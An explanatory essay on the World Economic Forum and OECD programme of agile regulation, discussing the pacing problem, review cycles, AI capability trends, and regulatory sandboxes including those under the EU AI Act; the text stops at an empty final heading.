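# The World Economic Forum and OECD case for agile regulation of AI

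## The two documents and the problem they address

Under agile regulation, a government monitors how its rules work and revises them as a technology and its effects become clearer. Its advocates contrast this with the common practice of writing a rule once and leaving it unchanged. The approach applies to emerging technologies in general, including delivery drones, gene editing and artificial intelligence. Two international bodies have urged governments to adopt it. In 2018 the World Economic Forum (WEF) published a white paper on what it calls agile governance, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) followed with a formal Recommendation in 2021.

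The two texts carry very different authority. The WEF, a Geneva foundation best known for its annual meeting in Davos, brings companies and governments together but cannot bind either, so its white papers are only proposals. The OECD is an organisation of 38 governments, and its Council can adopt binding decisions. However, the vast majority of the roughly 270 OECD instruments in force are not legally binding (OECD, 2025), and the 2021 Recommendation is one of these. A government that accepts the Recommendation becomes an "Adherent", whether or not it is an OECD member. Adherents make a political commitment to the Recommendation's principles, and the OECD expects them to do their best to carry them out.

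### From the white paper to the Recommendation

The WEF's campaign began in January 2018, a few months before the white paper, with an article that announced a global initiative on agile governance and discussed a "new normal" of governing beyond government (World Economic Forum, 2018). A second article, in February, explained why companies should take part (World Economic Forum, 2018). Citizens increasingly expected them to help govern advanced technology, and executives surveyed by the consultancy Accenture felt a duty to write policy for emerging digital industries themselves.

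The World Economic Forum's white paper *Agile Governance*, published on 24 April 2018, defines its subject as "adaptive, human-centred, inclusive and sustainable policymaking", and adds that governments no longer make policy alone. This combines two independent ideas, one about how often rules change and the other about who makes them. An argument for revising rules often is therefore not an argument for sharing power with firms. A ministry could revise its rules every six months without consulting any company, or it could hand a subject over to industry and never review it.

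Urenio Watch's *Agile Governance Reimagining Policy-making in the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2018), a short summary from the same month, lists tools such as policy labs and regulatory sandboxes. In policy labs, officials try out draft policies. Regulatory sandboxes are time-limited trials of a product under a regulator's supervision. The summary also mentions systems thinking, design thinking, the use of technology in governing, and closer work between regulators and innovators. The "Fourth Industrial Revolution" is the WEF's name for simultaneous breakthroughs in digital, biological and physical technology.

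In December 2020 the WEF turned the idea into a manual for officials. The World Economic Forum's *Agile Regulation for the Fourth Industrial Revolution* (2020) presents itself as building on the white paper, and it openly borrows from agile technology development, in which teams respond to change instead of following a fixed plan. It sets out seven approaches:

- looking ahead for new technologies and their implications;
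- outcome-focused regulation, which fixes the result a firm must achieve and leaves the method to the firm;
- supervised experiments;
- monitoring and enforcement with data;
- self-regulation and co-regulation with industry;
- coordination among regulators within a country;
- cooperation between countries.

In the toolkit's preface, the WEF declares the "regulate-and-forget" era over, but the toolkit itself is more modest. It states that it is not a guide to good practice, because in many cases there is too little evidence of impact to recommend the methods definitively. It also acknowledges that research on the effects of foresight, the first approach it lists, is limited, so regulators can hardly know how much foresight work to do.

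The toolkit also announced that the OECD would follow in 2021 with principles for rule-making in the Fourth Industrial Revolution. The OECD developed these through its own process. According to its *Draft Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021), a note by the Secretary-General, the organisation's Regulatory Policy Committee discussed a concept note in November 2019, and delegates asked for principles then. Drafts circulated in 2020 and 2021, and academics, officials, civil society and business commented on them. The committee approved the text on 20 July 2021, and ministers adopted it on 6 October. The preamble cites only earlier OECD instruments, but the two organisations plainly share a vocabulary and a diagnosis of the problem.

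### What the Recommendation asks of governments

The OECD's short *Recommendation of the Council for Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* (2021) gives its advice in four groups. The first covers the tools governments use to assess rules, such as regulatory impact assessment, a systematic estimate of a proposed rule's costs and benefits. It advises governments that adhere to the Recommendation to make these assessments more flexible and repeat them, consult citizens and small firms from early on, and look at evidence from abroad. The second covers cooperation among departments and levels of government at home, and between countries.

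Under governance frameworks, the Recommendation tells Adherents to scan for coming technologies, focus rules on outcomes, allow supervised trials, and, where the government can monitor the results, use approaches that are not legally binding. The final group deals with enforcement. Regulators should use data to find and rank risks, consider enforcement while a law is still in draft, and work with their counterparts on investigations.

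The OECD's longer *Practical Guidance on Agile Regulatory Governance to Harness Innovation* accompanies the Recommendation. Ministers did not adopt it as part of the Recommendation. The Regulatory Policy Committee approved it and may change it at any time. Most of its advice consists of approaches that "could be considered". In it, the committee calls for a shift from "regulate and forget" to "adapt and learn", the programme's best-known phrase, which does not appear in the Recommendation.

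Under the "adapt and learn" approach, officials keep assessing, consulting and reviewing while a rule is in force, instead of completing each stage once, in order. They use what they learn from each to inform the others. When drafting a rule, they decide what data they will need and include a duty to review the rule. They then monitor its effects continuously. In the WEF's version, regulators start with soft law (guidance, codes of practice and voluntary standards) and turn it into binding rules when the technology is fully mature.

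One of the toolkit's examples is Japan's transport ministry, which exempted self-driving vehicles from some ordinary requirements so that companies could test them. The ministry worked with industry to write voluntary technical requirements for the trials, adapted them as data came in, and planned to make them final once enough of the vehicles were on the market.

Both bodies acknowledge that agile regulation has drawbacks. The OECD guidance warns that flexible rules give officials more discretion and somewhat reduce predictability, legal protection and stability, and it asks governments to weigh that trade-off case by case. The Recommendation's preamble also says that innovation is "not an end in itself". Readers have nonetheless seen the Recommendation as pro-innovation. In a commentary for George Washington University, for example, Desjardins read it as a signal that the OECD values regulation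 focused on promoting innovation.

### The pacing problem

The case for agile regulation starts from the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the rules that govern it. The 2021 OECD note gives two reasons: the process for changing rules is slow, and governments often do not know how an innovation will affect markets and society. Even if they could change rules faster, they would often still not know what a better rule would look like.

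The World Economic Forum toolkit also describes two other problems. The coordination problem arises when a product falls partly outside a regulator's sector or territory. The responsibility problem is deciding who must manage a risk when many parties contributed to the product. The OECD gives the example of an accident caused by a machine containing AI, where it is hard to apportion liability for the damage. Neither problem has much to do with the speed of technological change, since a regulator with no authority over a foreign developer would still have none if technology stopped changing.

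*Regulating for the future*, a chapter of the OECD's 2025 *Regulatory Policy Outlook*, discusses the Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy. While a technology is young, a government could still steer it but does not know what harm it will do. Once the harm is visible, firms and users have built so much around the technology that it is hard to change. In the OECD's version, people accept rules more readily at an early stage, when evidence is thin, than later, when it is plentiful.

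Adapt and learn is meant as a middle course between the two, and it works well for the early half of the dilemma, because a regulator who expects to revise a rule can risk acting on weak evidence. It helps much less with the later half. If regulators rely on soft law until the technology is fully mature, as the WEF suggests, they will write binding rules just when, on Collingridge's account, those rules are hardest to impose. The OECD seems aware of this danger, since its guidance warns governments not to make non-binding approaches their default.

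### How far the premise holds

The evidence that rules lag is weaker than the two organisations' confidence suggests. The World Economic Forum cites a UK study in which 92% of businesses expected to lose revenue if regulators failed to keep pace with disruptive change over the next two to three years, and another in which only 29% thought that regulation let innovative products reach the market efficiently. These are the opinions of firms that would gain from lighter rules. The toolkit also cites an analysis by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that 67% of the sections in the US Code of Federal Regulations have never changed since their creation. But a rule that has never changed, such as a ban on selling contaminated food, may not be obsolete.

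However, according to the toolkit itself, existing rules often leave far more room for innovation than businesses realise, and new and small firms find the rules especially hard to understand. In such cases the firm lacks information, and a regulator can solve the problem by offering competent advice by telephone, without rewriting the rules.

The OECD's position in 2025 was also mixed. Its April announcement of the Outlook, *Simpler, more streamlined and smarter regulations are required to address evolving policy* (2025), said that regulatory frameworks often lag behind technological progress. But in the chapter on technology, the OECD reports that many governments have reviewed their existing systems and concluded that several elements still work in the digital age. It supports this with a study of 14 proposals for AI-specific rules in OECD and G20 economies, which found that most were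 converging on flexible frameworks that scale with risk.

The "systems" in this finding are the procedures governments use to make rules, such as consultation and later evaluation. The OECD did not find that existing laws already cover AI, and the 14 texts were proposals for new ones. The OECD also says that governments' use of these procedures for AI still needs to be evaluated in practice.

The same chapter also notes, perhaps more importantly, that successive OECD Outlooks have found member governments further behind in evaluating rules after adoption than in using the other tools. Some rules are therefore outdated because nobody went back to them, which would be a fault at any speed of technical change. This is a decent argument for adapt and learn, but it does not depend on the pacing problem.

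Legal scholars have more directly questioned the idea that law is in a race with technology. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian law professor, argued in 2007 that complaints about law falling behind combine several separate problems. A new practice may need to be banned or encouraged; it may be unclear how an old rule applies; the rule may now cover too much or too little; or it may have lost its purpose. If she is right, "keeping up" is a poor description of the task, because each problem needs its own remedy and many new products cause none of them. The American law professor Gary Marchant argued in 2011, though not in response to her, that the gap is real and growing, because legislatures, agencies and courts have become slower to adjust while technology has sped up. Even a government that correctly identifies its problem can therefore wait years for a remedy.

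These positions are compatible, and together they support a narrower claim than the slogan. Faster revision helps when officials know which rule has failed and the process of changing it is the obstacle, but it helps little when they do not know what is wrong or lack the authority to act.

### How the advice reached AI policy

AI was on the list from the start, but the OECD had already adopted a separate Recommendation on it in 2019. Under Principle 2.3 of that document, governments should promote an agile policy environment that helps trustworthy AI move from research into use, consider controlled experiments in which developers can test their systems, and review and adapt their rules as they apply to AI. The OECD therefore recommended agility for AI two years before it did so for technology in general. It revised the AI Recommendation in 2024 to keep up with technical developments, adding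 outcome-based approaches to Principle 2.3. Neither Recommendation is legally binding.

By 2025 the OECD was also using the agile programme to criticise how governments handle AI. MLex's *AI regulation could hold back other technologies, OECD warns* (2025) summarises an OECD report arguing that overseeing AI through codes of practice and self-regulation fits badly with the stricter rules for fields such as synthetic biology, where researchers increasingly use AI. The OECD feared that the mismatch would hold those fields back. It did not regard voluntary rules as agile merely because they were light, and it recommended more agile oversight, more experiments such as sandboxes, and more collaboration.

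The WEF moved in the same direction less formally. In its 2020 toolkit, it had already presented Singapore's voluntary AI governance framework, which the authorities update regularly, as a model of soft law. In November 2023 it published an article by Charmaine Ng and Edson Prestes whose title called for an agile approach to regulating AI. In 2025 it launched a Global Regulatory Innovation Platform with the government of the United Arab Emirates, whose testing licences for innovators had also featured in the toolkit.

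### The five-year review

In line with its own advice, the OECD planned a review of the Recommendation. The OECD Council instructed the Regulatory Policy Committee to report on the Recommendation's implementation, dissemination and continued relevance within five years of adoption, by 6 October 2026. Searches in early December 2026 found no such report, though the committee may have sent one to the Council without publishing it. The OECD update of June 2025, issued before the report was due, does not include this Recommendation among the 11 on which committees had reported over the previous year.

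Even if the OECD's report had been on time, it might not have answered the main question, which is whether agile regulation produces better rules. The OECD planned to base the report mainly on existing work and on its regular survey of regulatory practice, with a few questions added. Such a survey can show how many governments have adopted sandboxes or review clauses, but it is much less suited to measuring the quality of the resulting rules.

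## Rules that are revised in short cycles

The WEF and the OECD both recommend a cycle of six steps, though neither sets them out in a single list. Officials scan for coming technologies, make an early and light assessment of a possible rule, write the rule around an outcome, monitor its effects with live data, review it while it is in force, and revise it. Each step provides information needed for the next.

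### Scanning the horizon

Horizon scanning is a search for early signs of technologies that may call for new rules. In the World Economic Forum's version, officials start with desk research. They list the innovations they expect within a set period, roughly estimate each one's economic, social and environmental value, and ask whether regulation would be needed to secure the benefits or prevent harm. They then test the list with innovators, including those outside established firms, as well as academics and civil society, and rank what is left. The WEF concedes that the ranking is far from exact. A high rank does not commit officials to a new rule, since they must still consider other remedies.

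A scan can also lead to a decision to wait. The UK's Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises the government on new technology, reviewed quantum technologies and judged most of them too immature for legislation. The OECD's 2025 Outlook reports that the council suggested looking one to three years ahead for applications that had at least reached the demonstration stage, and further ahead for the rest.

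Officials can foresee that a field will need regulation without foreseeing which products will emerge from it. The Irish law professor Deirdre Ahern (2025), in *The New Anticipatory Governance Culture for Innovation*, treats the European Union's AI Act as one of the most striking examples of foresight driving policy. EU leaders called for urgency on AI in 2017, and the European Commission proposed the law in 2021. Lawmakers then had to deal with the arrival of generative AI in the middle of their negotiations. Foresight helped get the work started early, but the drafters still did not know what the law would need to contain. Ahern also describes a good foresight unit as resource-heavy.

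### Assessing early and lightly

To assess a rule's impact, officials need a list of options (including taking no action), an estimate of the risks, and data on costs and benefits. For a new technology, little of that data exists. In its practical guidance, the OECD suggests assessing more than once. It accepts that analysis which is "more frequent and iterative, if sometimes less thorough" may suit some cases better. Officials make a first estimate and update it as results come in from trials or from the rule itself. The bodies that check the quality of assessments could likewise give short opinions along the way instead of a single comprehensive one.

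Revising rules in short cycles depends on the government revisiting its first assessment. A thin assessment is reasonable as a first draft, but if the government never makes another, agile regulation is worse than the method it replaces.

### Fixing the outcome

The WEF's main example of outcome-focused regulation is Rwanda's approach to drones. In many countries, prescriptive aviation rules hinder drones that fly autonomously or out of the operator's sight. The Rwanda Civil Aviation Authority, working with the WEF, instead set thresholds of acceptable risk and required manufacturers and operators to show how they would meet them. Any type of drone operation is possible in any location under this framework. According to the WEF, businesses have since started using drones to deliver medical products, inspect infrastructure, spray crops and survey land.

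This evidence is rather one-sided, because the WEF helped to design the rules and reports new businesses, not accident rates. But the example does show why the method is attractive. When a new type of drone appears, the manufacturer has to make the case that it is safe, so the authority does not have to write a new rule for it.

The WEF admits two weaknesses. First, firms may lack the capacity or skill to work out what they must do, and some may lack the motive. A firm that cannot tell whether it has done enough will do too much or too little, depending on its appetite for risk. Second, regulators may be unable to check compliance. Judging an operator's evidence about risk takes far more expertise than seeing whether a drone stayed below a fixed altitude.

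The WEF recommends soft law, such as guidance on how to comply, to address the firms' problem. But such guidance is in effect a detailed rule that someone has to keep current, so it brings back part of the trouble that outcome-focused rules were meant to remove. The WEF warns that outdated guidance may be worse than none. It looks to new monitoring technology to address the regulators' problem. It also concedes that prescriptive rules may work better where conditions change slowly and every firm should take the same steps.

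The American legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed a similar choice in 1992 as a question of when to spend money on working out the details of a law. A precise rule costs more to write, while a broad standard costs more to interpret each time it is applied. On that reasoning, outcome-focused rules suit novel and varied cases, but once thousands of firms face the same question, it is cheaper for the regulator to answer it once in a precise rule.

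### Monitoring, review and revision

A rule that sets required outcomes depends on good data about those outcomes, so the OECD wants officials to decide what data they need, and who will collect it, while the rule is still a proposal.

Some outcomes are easy to monitor. In Australia, the Murray-Darling river basin authority uses sensors to report water levels and temperatures in near real time. Market abuse is harder to monitor. The US Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to detect insider trading, but two of its tools were trained on the agency's own past enforcement work. The OECD points out that the algorithms may therefore miss novel forms of the offence. The same problem would arise with any new technology, since regulators most need to hear about harms they have never seen.

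The next step is review, which lawmakers can require in two ways. Under a review clause, officials must examine the rule at a set time, but the rule stays in force whatever they do, so they may write a report and change nothing. Under a sunset clause, the rule lapses unless the government acts to extend it. A useful protection may therefore lapse when the legislature is busy or divided, and firms that dislike the rule need only cause delay.

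The World Economic Forum notes that a fixed review date gives businesses some certainty but can leave a bad rule in force until then. Some jurisdictions instead tie the review to a trigger, such as a measured outcome.

Even a good review achieves little if nobody has time to change the law. New Zealand's government treats regulatory systems as assets that need regular upkeep, and encourages ministries to bundle small amendments into a single bill so that parliament can approve them sooner. This works for maintenance, but a change to who bears a risk, or how much risk they bear, will still need a proper debate.

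### A full cycle: Japan's self-driving cars

Japan's transport ministry came closest to the whole cycle, at least in its plan. As the World Economic Forum described it in 2020, the plan went well beyond the exemptions and voluntary requirements for trial vehicles.

Each step of the cycle has a counterpart in the plan. Foresight was comparatively easy because automotive experts already described a path from partial to full automation. The trials produced data that an ordinary impact assessment would have lacked. The ministry used those data to adapt its technical requirements, which it kept in line with the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules. After making the requirements final, it planned to keep monitoring cars on the road, eventually in real time. It aimed for a stable, outcome-focused framework in which this monitoring would balance the need for testing before sale and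 prompt further changes.

The international part of this process has since completed one cycle of revision. In June 2020 the UN forum adopted a rule for cars that keep their lane without the driver's help at up to 60 km/h, and two years later it raised the limit to 130 km/h.

Self-driving cars are a favourable case for revising rules in short cycles, however. One ministry had authority over a single kind of product. The cars need approval before sale, and their failures tend to be visible because they happen on public roads. A general-purpose AI model has thousands of uses that fall under many regulators, and a biased hiring decision is harder to detect than a car crash.

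### How many governments do this

Most governments have not adopted much of the cycle. In the OECD's 2024 survey of its 38 members and the European Union, about a third said their impact assessments address innovation-related challenges. Fewer said the same of their evaluations of existing rules. About a third of members use data-driven methods to monitor the effects of laws, and most of them started recently.

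Even these figures probably overstate the programme's progress. Governments that adapted their impact assessments typically changed a template or added guidance on how a rule might affect innovation. Finland, for example, issued such guidance to its law drafters in 2022. This is useful, but a ministry can consider innovation carefully in a single assessment and never repeat it. The survey therefore does not measure how many governments repeat their assessments.

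The OECD's repeated finding that its members lag in evaluating rules after adopting them is more worrying, because the cycle cannot be completed without that step. The problem extends beyond OECD members. APEC's *Project Report on Adopting Agile Regulatory Governance to Foster Innovation* (2026), which draws on a survey of Asia-Pacific economies, identifies gaps in foresight, coordination and review after implementation.

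### Certainty, discretion and thin analysis

An old argument against short cycles is that people need to know the law in order to follow it. In 1964, the American legal philosopher Lon Fuller listed eight ways of failing to make law, one of which was to change the rules so often that people cannot guide their conduct by them. Frequent revision also makes more work for firms, which must read the rule again after each change and perhaps redesign a product. This presumably falls hardest on the small firms that already struggle to understand the rules.

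Ahern argues that gaps in regulation also create uncertainty, since a rule's stable wording is of little use to a firm that cannot tell how the rule applies to its new product. Ahern thinks that reducing the lag matters more for developing markets than getting a rule perfect at the first attempt, and that governments can aim higher when they know they can adjust later. But Ahern also thinks that rapid policy changes should be rare in complex fields at an early stage, as they already are. This narrows the disagreement with Fuller, since both could accept a rule that officials review often but rarely change.

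The OECD gives a similar reply on predictability. It says governments should keep prescriptive rules where legal certainty requires them and publish clear guidance on how to comply with the others. This is sensible, though it gives officials considerable discretion to decide which cases need certainty.

The OECD relies on openness and supervision to control discretion. It asks for continuous public consultation, and for enforcement based on transparent and objective criteria, including a firm's record of compliance. It also wants independent oversight bodies that can examine the whole decision-making process and have the resources to do so. These safeguards would help, but they take time and money, and a government that adopted agile methods to move faster will be tempted to cut back on them.

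The reply on thin analysis is the least convincing of the three. The OECD says that lighter assessments should come with earlier and more active reviews, so that later evidence makes up for what the first assessment lacked. This is right in principle, but evaluating rules after adoption is the part of the job that OECD members do least well. A government that adopts lighter assessments now and leaves the reviews for later will end up with less analysis in total. It would be safer to shorten the first assessment only when a second one is already required by law and funded.

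### Whether the cycle can keep up with AI

The best-known measure of AI's pace is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Before METR updated its chart in November 2026, it showed time horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In the update, METR found that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

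At that pace, the length of task that AI can complete doubles three times a year. If the trend holds, it rises eightfold during a one-year regulatory cycle and 64-fold during a two-year one. Two years is not slow for rule-making. The UN forum took that long to raise its speed limit, and the OECD's non-binding Recommendation took 23 months to go from concept note to adoption. After the first review of that text, the OECD has to review it only every ten years.

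The trend has also accelerated. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019, which implies slightly more than a threefold rise in a year. A regulator that chose an annual review on that basis would now face more than twice the change it had planned for. This is a good reason to tie reviews of AI rules to triggers as well as dates.

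The numbers should be read with care, however. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledged that the original tasks all involved software engineering or research, and the newer figure still rests largely on software. Newsroom America also reports that models remain weaker where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

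Multiplying the time horizon by the same factor also does not always mean the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. The tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The relationship between task length and difficulty is close to regular above 30 minutes, so this affects the history of the trend more than its present stage.

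The technology writer Ramez Naam makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026). He compares extrapolations of METR's measure with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks their models complete 80% of the time. The extrapolations are 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. If Naam is right, AI's effect on ordinary work is growing much more slowly than the charts suggest, and regulators have more time. But it is hard to say how much more, and even at the older pace of doubling every seven months, METR's measure would rise more than tenfold during a two-year revision cycle.

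Legislation cannot plausibly be revised at such rates, but it may not need to be, because some rules still work as AI agents take on longer tasks. For example, a law that required a person to approve each step an agent takes would be workable for tasks that last a few minutes, but not when the agent works alone for a day. A law that made the company liable for any unauthorised payment by the agent would apply equally well in both cases, because it refers to the harm rather than how the agent works. Outcome-focused rules should therefore become outdated more slowly than the technology, although a new capability can still cause a harm that lawmakers did not anticipate.

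The methods for checking compliance become outdated quickly. The OECD observes that governments mostly use outcome-based rules where they can easily set and monitor targets, and that evidence of their effectiveness in digital technologies is still lacking. AI makes monitoring harder. In METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that the capabilities they track are also becoming more difficult to measure. A regulator would do better to leave the rule alone and update its tests every few months. The OECD already advises regular review of the indicators behind outcome-focused rules, and a three-month cycle for the tests would be shorter than one doubling period.

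## Sandboxes and supervised trials

Japan's exemptions for self-driving cars are one example of a regulator relaxing a rule for a short time and watching what happens. The best-known form of this practice is the regulatory sandbox. The OECD defines a sandbox, in the glossary to its practical guidance, as a limited waiver or flexibility that lets firms test new business models under reduced requirements, often with safeguards for consumers and other regulatory aims.

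According to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025), the idea of a regulatory sandbox came from Mark Walport, then the UK government's chief scientific adviser, who modelled it on clinical trials. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises British financial firms, opened the first sandbox in 2016. The comparison with clinical trials slightly overstates the rigour of sandboxes, which, unlike most drug trials, normally have no control group.

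### What is and is not a sandbox

Some governments also use the word "sandbox" for advice services, so the World Economic Forum toolkit avoids it. In an advice service, officials explain how existing rules apply to a new product but do not supervise a test. The toolkit found such services in more than 50 jurisdictions. They cost less than trials and can help more firms, but the regulator learns less from them about whether its rules work.

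An "operational sandbox" is a technical environment in which developers can test software or use data under controlled conditions, and running one does not require waiving any rules. The EU's Testing and Experimentation Facilities for AI are arguably of this type, according to the Datasphere Initiative's *Sandboxes and AI innovation in Europe*.

In a prize challenge, the regulator picks a problem and invites firms to solve it. The Solicitors Regulation Authority in England and Wales ran one to make legal help more accessible. The challenge attracted over 100 entries and supported eight finalists. One of the two winners, the charity Mencap, designed a chatbot that gives legal advice to people with learning disabilities. The World Economic Forum considers challenges among the most expensive and risky experiments, because the regulator may back a product that then fails in the market.

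### The legal power to experiment

A regulator needs the power to grant exemptions from a law, even for an experiment. An experimentation clause provides that power.

Italy adopted an unusually broad sandbox in 2020, known as the "right to innovate". If an existing rule blocks a project, a company, university or research body can ask the central government for a temporary exemption. The exemption lasts up to a year, with one possible extension, and cannot cover criminal law or rules that protect health and the environment. After a successful trial, the government is expected to propose any permanent change needed, so that all businesses can benefit from the same rules.

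Germany instead has clauses for particular sectors, including energy, media and transport. With a general clause like Italy's, lawmakers need not guess which rule will obstruct the next invention. But a sectoral clause lets parliament decide in advance which protections officials may relax, which seems better where a failed trial could injure people.

### The six steps of a trial

The World Economic Forum divides a supervised trial into planning, access, triage, dialogue, testing and learning. One of its examples, San Francisco's pilot of shared electric scooters, illustrates most of these steps.

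During planning, officials find out what is holding firms back. If firms have misunderstood the rules, advice is enough. San Francisco had a harder problem because scooters raised concerns about safety and nuisance. The city's Board of Supervisors passed legislation to let the transport agency run a pilot.

The regulator then opens applications and publishes the relief it offers and the criteria for admission. Many regulators accept applications only at set times so they can manage the trials as a group. When they triage applications, they favour products that are novel, face a real regulatory barrier and could benefit the public. Many also check whether the applicant is financially viable and has obeyed the rules in the past. San Francisco received 12 applications and chose two companies.

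Next, the regulator and each firm agree on a protocol that covers the safeguards, what customers will be told and how to resolve disputes. San Francisco allowed at most 625 scooters for the first six months, with the cap rising to 2,500 if the companies met certain criteria.

During the test, the firm shares its data and reports problems as they arise. For products such as vehicles and medical devices, regulators may first require computer simulations or tests at a closed site. They then have to decide how much evidence from those tests is enough to justify a trial among the public.

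The final step is to change the rules for everyone, if the evidence supports it. San Francisco issued permits to four companies and drew on its pilot to set conditions on parking, complaints and work with local communities. This step is easy when the firm was exempt only from guidance. But changing legislation can take longer than the trial itself, so the World Economic Forum suggests starting the reform while the trial is under way. Otherwise the firm has to withdraw a product that worked, or the regulator has to extend an exemption that competitors lack.

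After the pilot, people took 6,700 scooter rides a day. As with Rwanda's drones, the World Economic Forum reports how much people used the technology but not how many users it injured.

### The OECD's safeguards

Under the OECD guidance, any exemption should address a well-defined regulatory gap, and officials should analyse in detail why it is needed. It should have a time limit so that participating firms do not keep an advantage. The regulator should choose the firms by fair criteria and set safeguards for citizens and the environment. An independent body could oversee the exemptions to reduce the risk of regulatory capture. The World Economic Forum adds that enforcement should be independent of the experiment.

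Outsiders can check whether a trial ended on time much more easily than they can tell whether the gap was well defined or the safeguards were adequate. The regulator makes those judgements, and it usually wants its trial to succeed. Independent oversight therefore deserves more emphasis than the OECD gives it. The OECD mentions it only as an example of what governments could do.

### What the evidence shows

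The best evidence on sandboxes concerns firms' ability to raise capital. In *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues studied the FCA's sandbox for companies that offer financial services through new technology. They used differences in when firms entered to isolate the effect of entry. They found that firms raised 15% more capital after entering and that their probability of raising capital rose by 50%. Entry also had a significant positive effect on survival and patenting.

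The FCA selects promising firms, so simply comparing them with firms outside the sandbox would exaggerate the benefit. The staggered timing reduces this problem, because firms that enter later can be compared with those that enter earlier. Some bias may remain, since a firm might apply just as it is preparing to seek investors.

Even if the estimate is accurate, it measures a benefit to the firms. Investors may be paying for something useful to the public, such as a product that now clearly complies with the law, or they may simply be treating admission as a seal of approval. The capital raised and the firms' survival don't show whether customers paid less or lost less money.

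There is some evidence of wider effects. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, found that the UK sandbox had positive spillovers for the industry, though these benefits may or may not reach its customers. Competition would benefit the public more directly, but Ahern notes that policymakers around the world have reported mixed findings on whether sandboxes increase it.

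The World Economic Forum admitted in 2020 that there was a "paucity of evidence" on regulatory experiments in general. It blamed their novelty and, in some cases, regulators' failure to evaluate them properly. The evidence had not improved much by November 2025. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and public trust*, which summarises a webinar held that month, says the impact of AI sandboxes is difficult to measure. It also says that turning results into better regulation remains challenging, even in Korea, which has considerable experience of such experiments.

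The Korean difficulty is more serious. A trial costs more than advice, and the main reason to pay the difference is that the regulator might improve its rules. If the rules stay the same, the sandbox only gives a few firms advice that they could have received for less money.

### AI sandboxes in Spain and Singapore

AI sandboxes have spread despite the thin evidence. The OECD post cites a count of more than 60 sandboxes related to AI, data and technology worldwide by February 2025.

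Spain's AI regulatory sandbox is the most advanced in the EU. It opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk AI systems, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026). "High-risk" is the EU AI Act's category for systems in sensitive uses, such as filtering job applicants. In December 2025 the Spanish supervisory agency drew on the pilot to publish guidelines on complying with the Act.

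Spain's pilot is a good example of the learning step, because firms outside the trial can use its guidelines too. But the guidelines explain how to follow the rules, and writing them is easier than revising the rules. The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were also not yet in force, so there was little for Spain to waive.

Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot brought 16 specialist testers together with 17 AI deployers from nine countries. The applications included chatbots and tools for healthcare, finance and human resources. One chatbot answered safely in English but leaked confidential information when the testers asked in Mandarin. In July 2025 Singapore followed the pilot with a sandbox in which testers check generative AI applications for faults such as false statements and data leaks.

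The OECD post doesn't mention Singapore waiving any rule, so the pilot was closer to a technical test than to a regulatory sandbox as the OECD defines it. Even so, the Mandarin leak was a specific fault that could have harmed people, and finding it is a clearer public benefit than anything in the funding study.

### The EU's design

The AI Act's sandboxes keep the rules in force but suspend the fines. The European Union's *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires every member state to have at least one national sandbox, alone or jointly with other member states. Participation is voluntary. A provider agrees a plan with the authority, then develops or tests its system for a limited time, sometimes in real-world conditions, before putting it on the market.

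If the provider keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith, the authority cannot fine it for breaching the Act. The provider remains liable for any damage the experiment causes to third parties. The authority can suspend a test, and can end it permanently if no effective mitigation is possible.

When a sandbox trial ends, the authority writes an exit report, which the bodies that later check the system must take "positively into account". Ahern doubts that this will attract many firms, because the sandbox offers neither relaxed rules nor the presumption of compliance that firms get by following the EU's official technical standards. But only one of those standards had appeared by October 2026, according to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service (EPRS) updated that month. For now, a sandbox may therefore be more useful than Ahern's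 comparison implies.

The member states were slow to set up sandboxes. In May 2026 the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, provisionally agreed to move the deadline for national sandboxes from August 2026 to August 2027. Only one of the 27 member states had a working sandbox at that point, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*. But Ahern counted the same number in August 2025, so the figure may leave out sandboxes that opened later.

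The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which made the agreement law, entered into force on 27 July. Countries now have until 2 August 2027 to open a sandbox. The first rules for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027, so if a country opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, firms will have only four months to use it before they have to comply. The amended Act also allows the EU's AI Office to open its own sandbox.

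The EU is also trying to make sandboxes for all technologies more alike. The Council announced common principles on 4 December 2026 (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). They cover eligibility, liability, ways to stop harmful experiments, and how to collect and analyse results. They also allow temporary exemptions from legal requirements. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, saw the Commission's September proposal for these principles as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The principles are not binding, but if countries evaluated their sandboxes in comparable ways, researchers would have much better data.

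### The American proposal to waive rules

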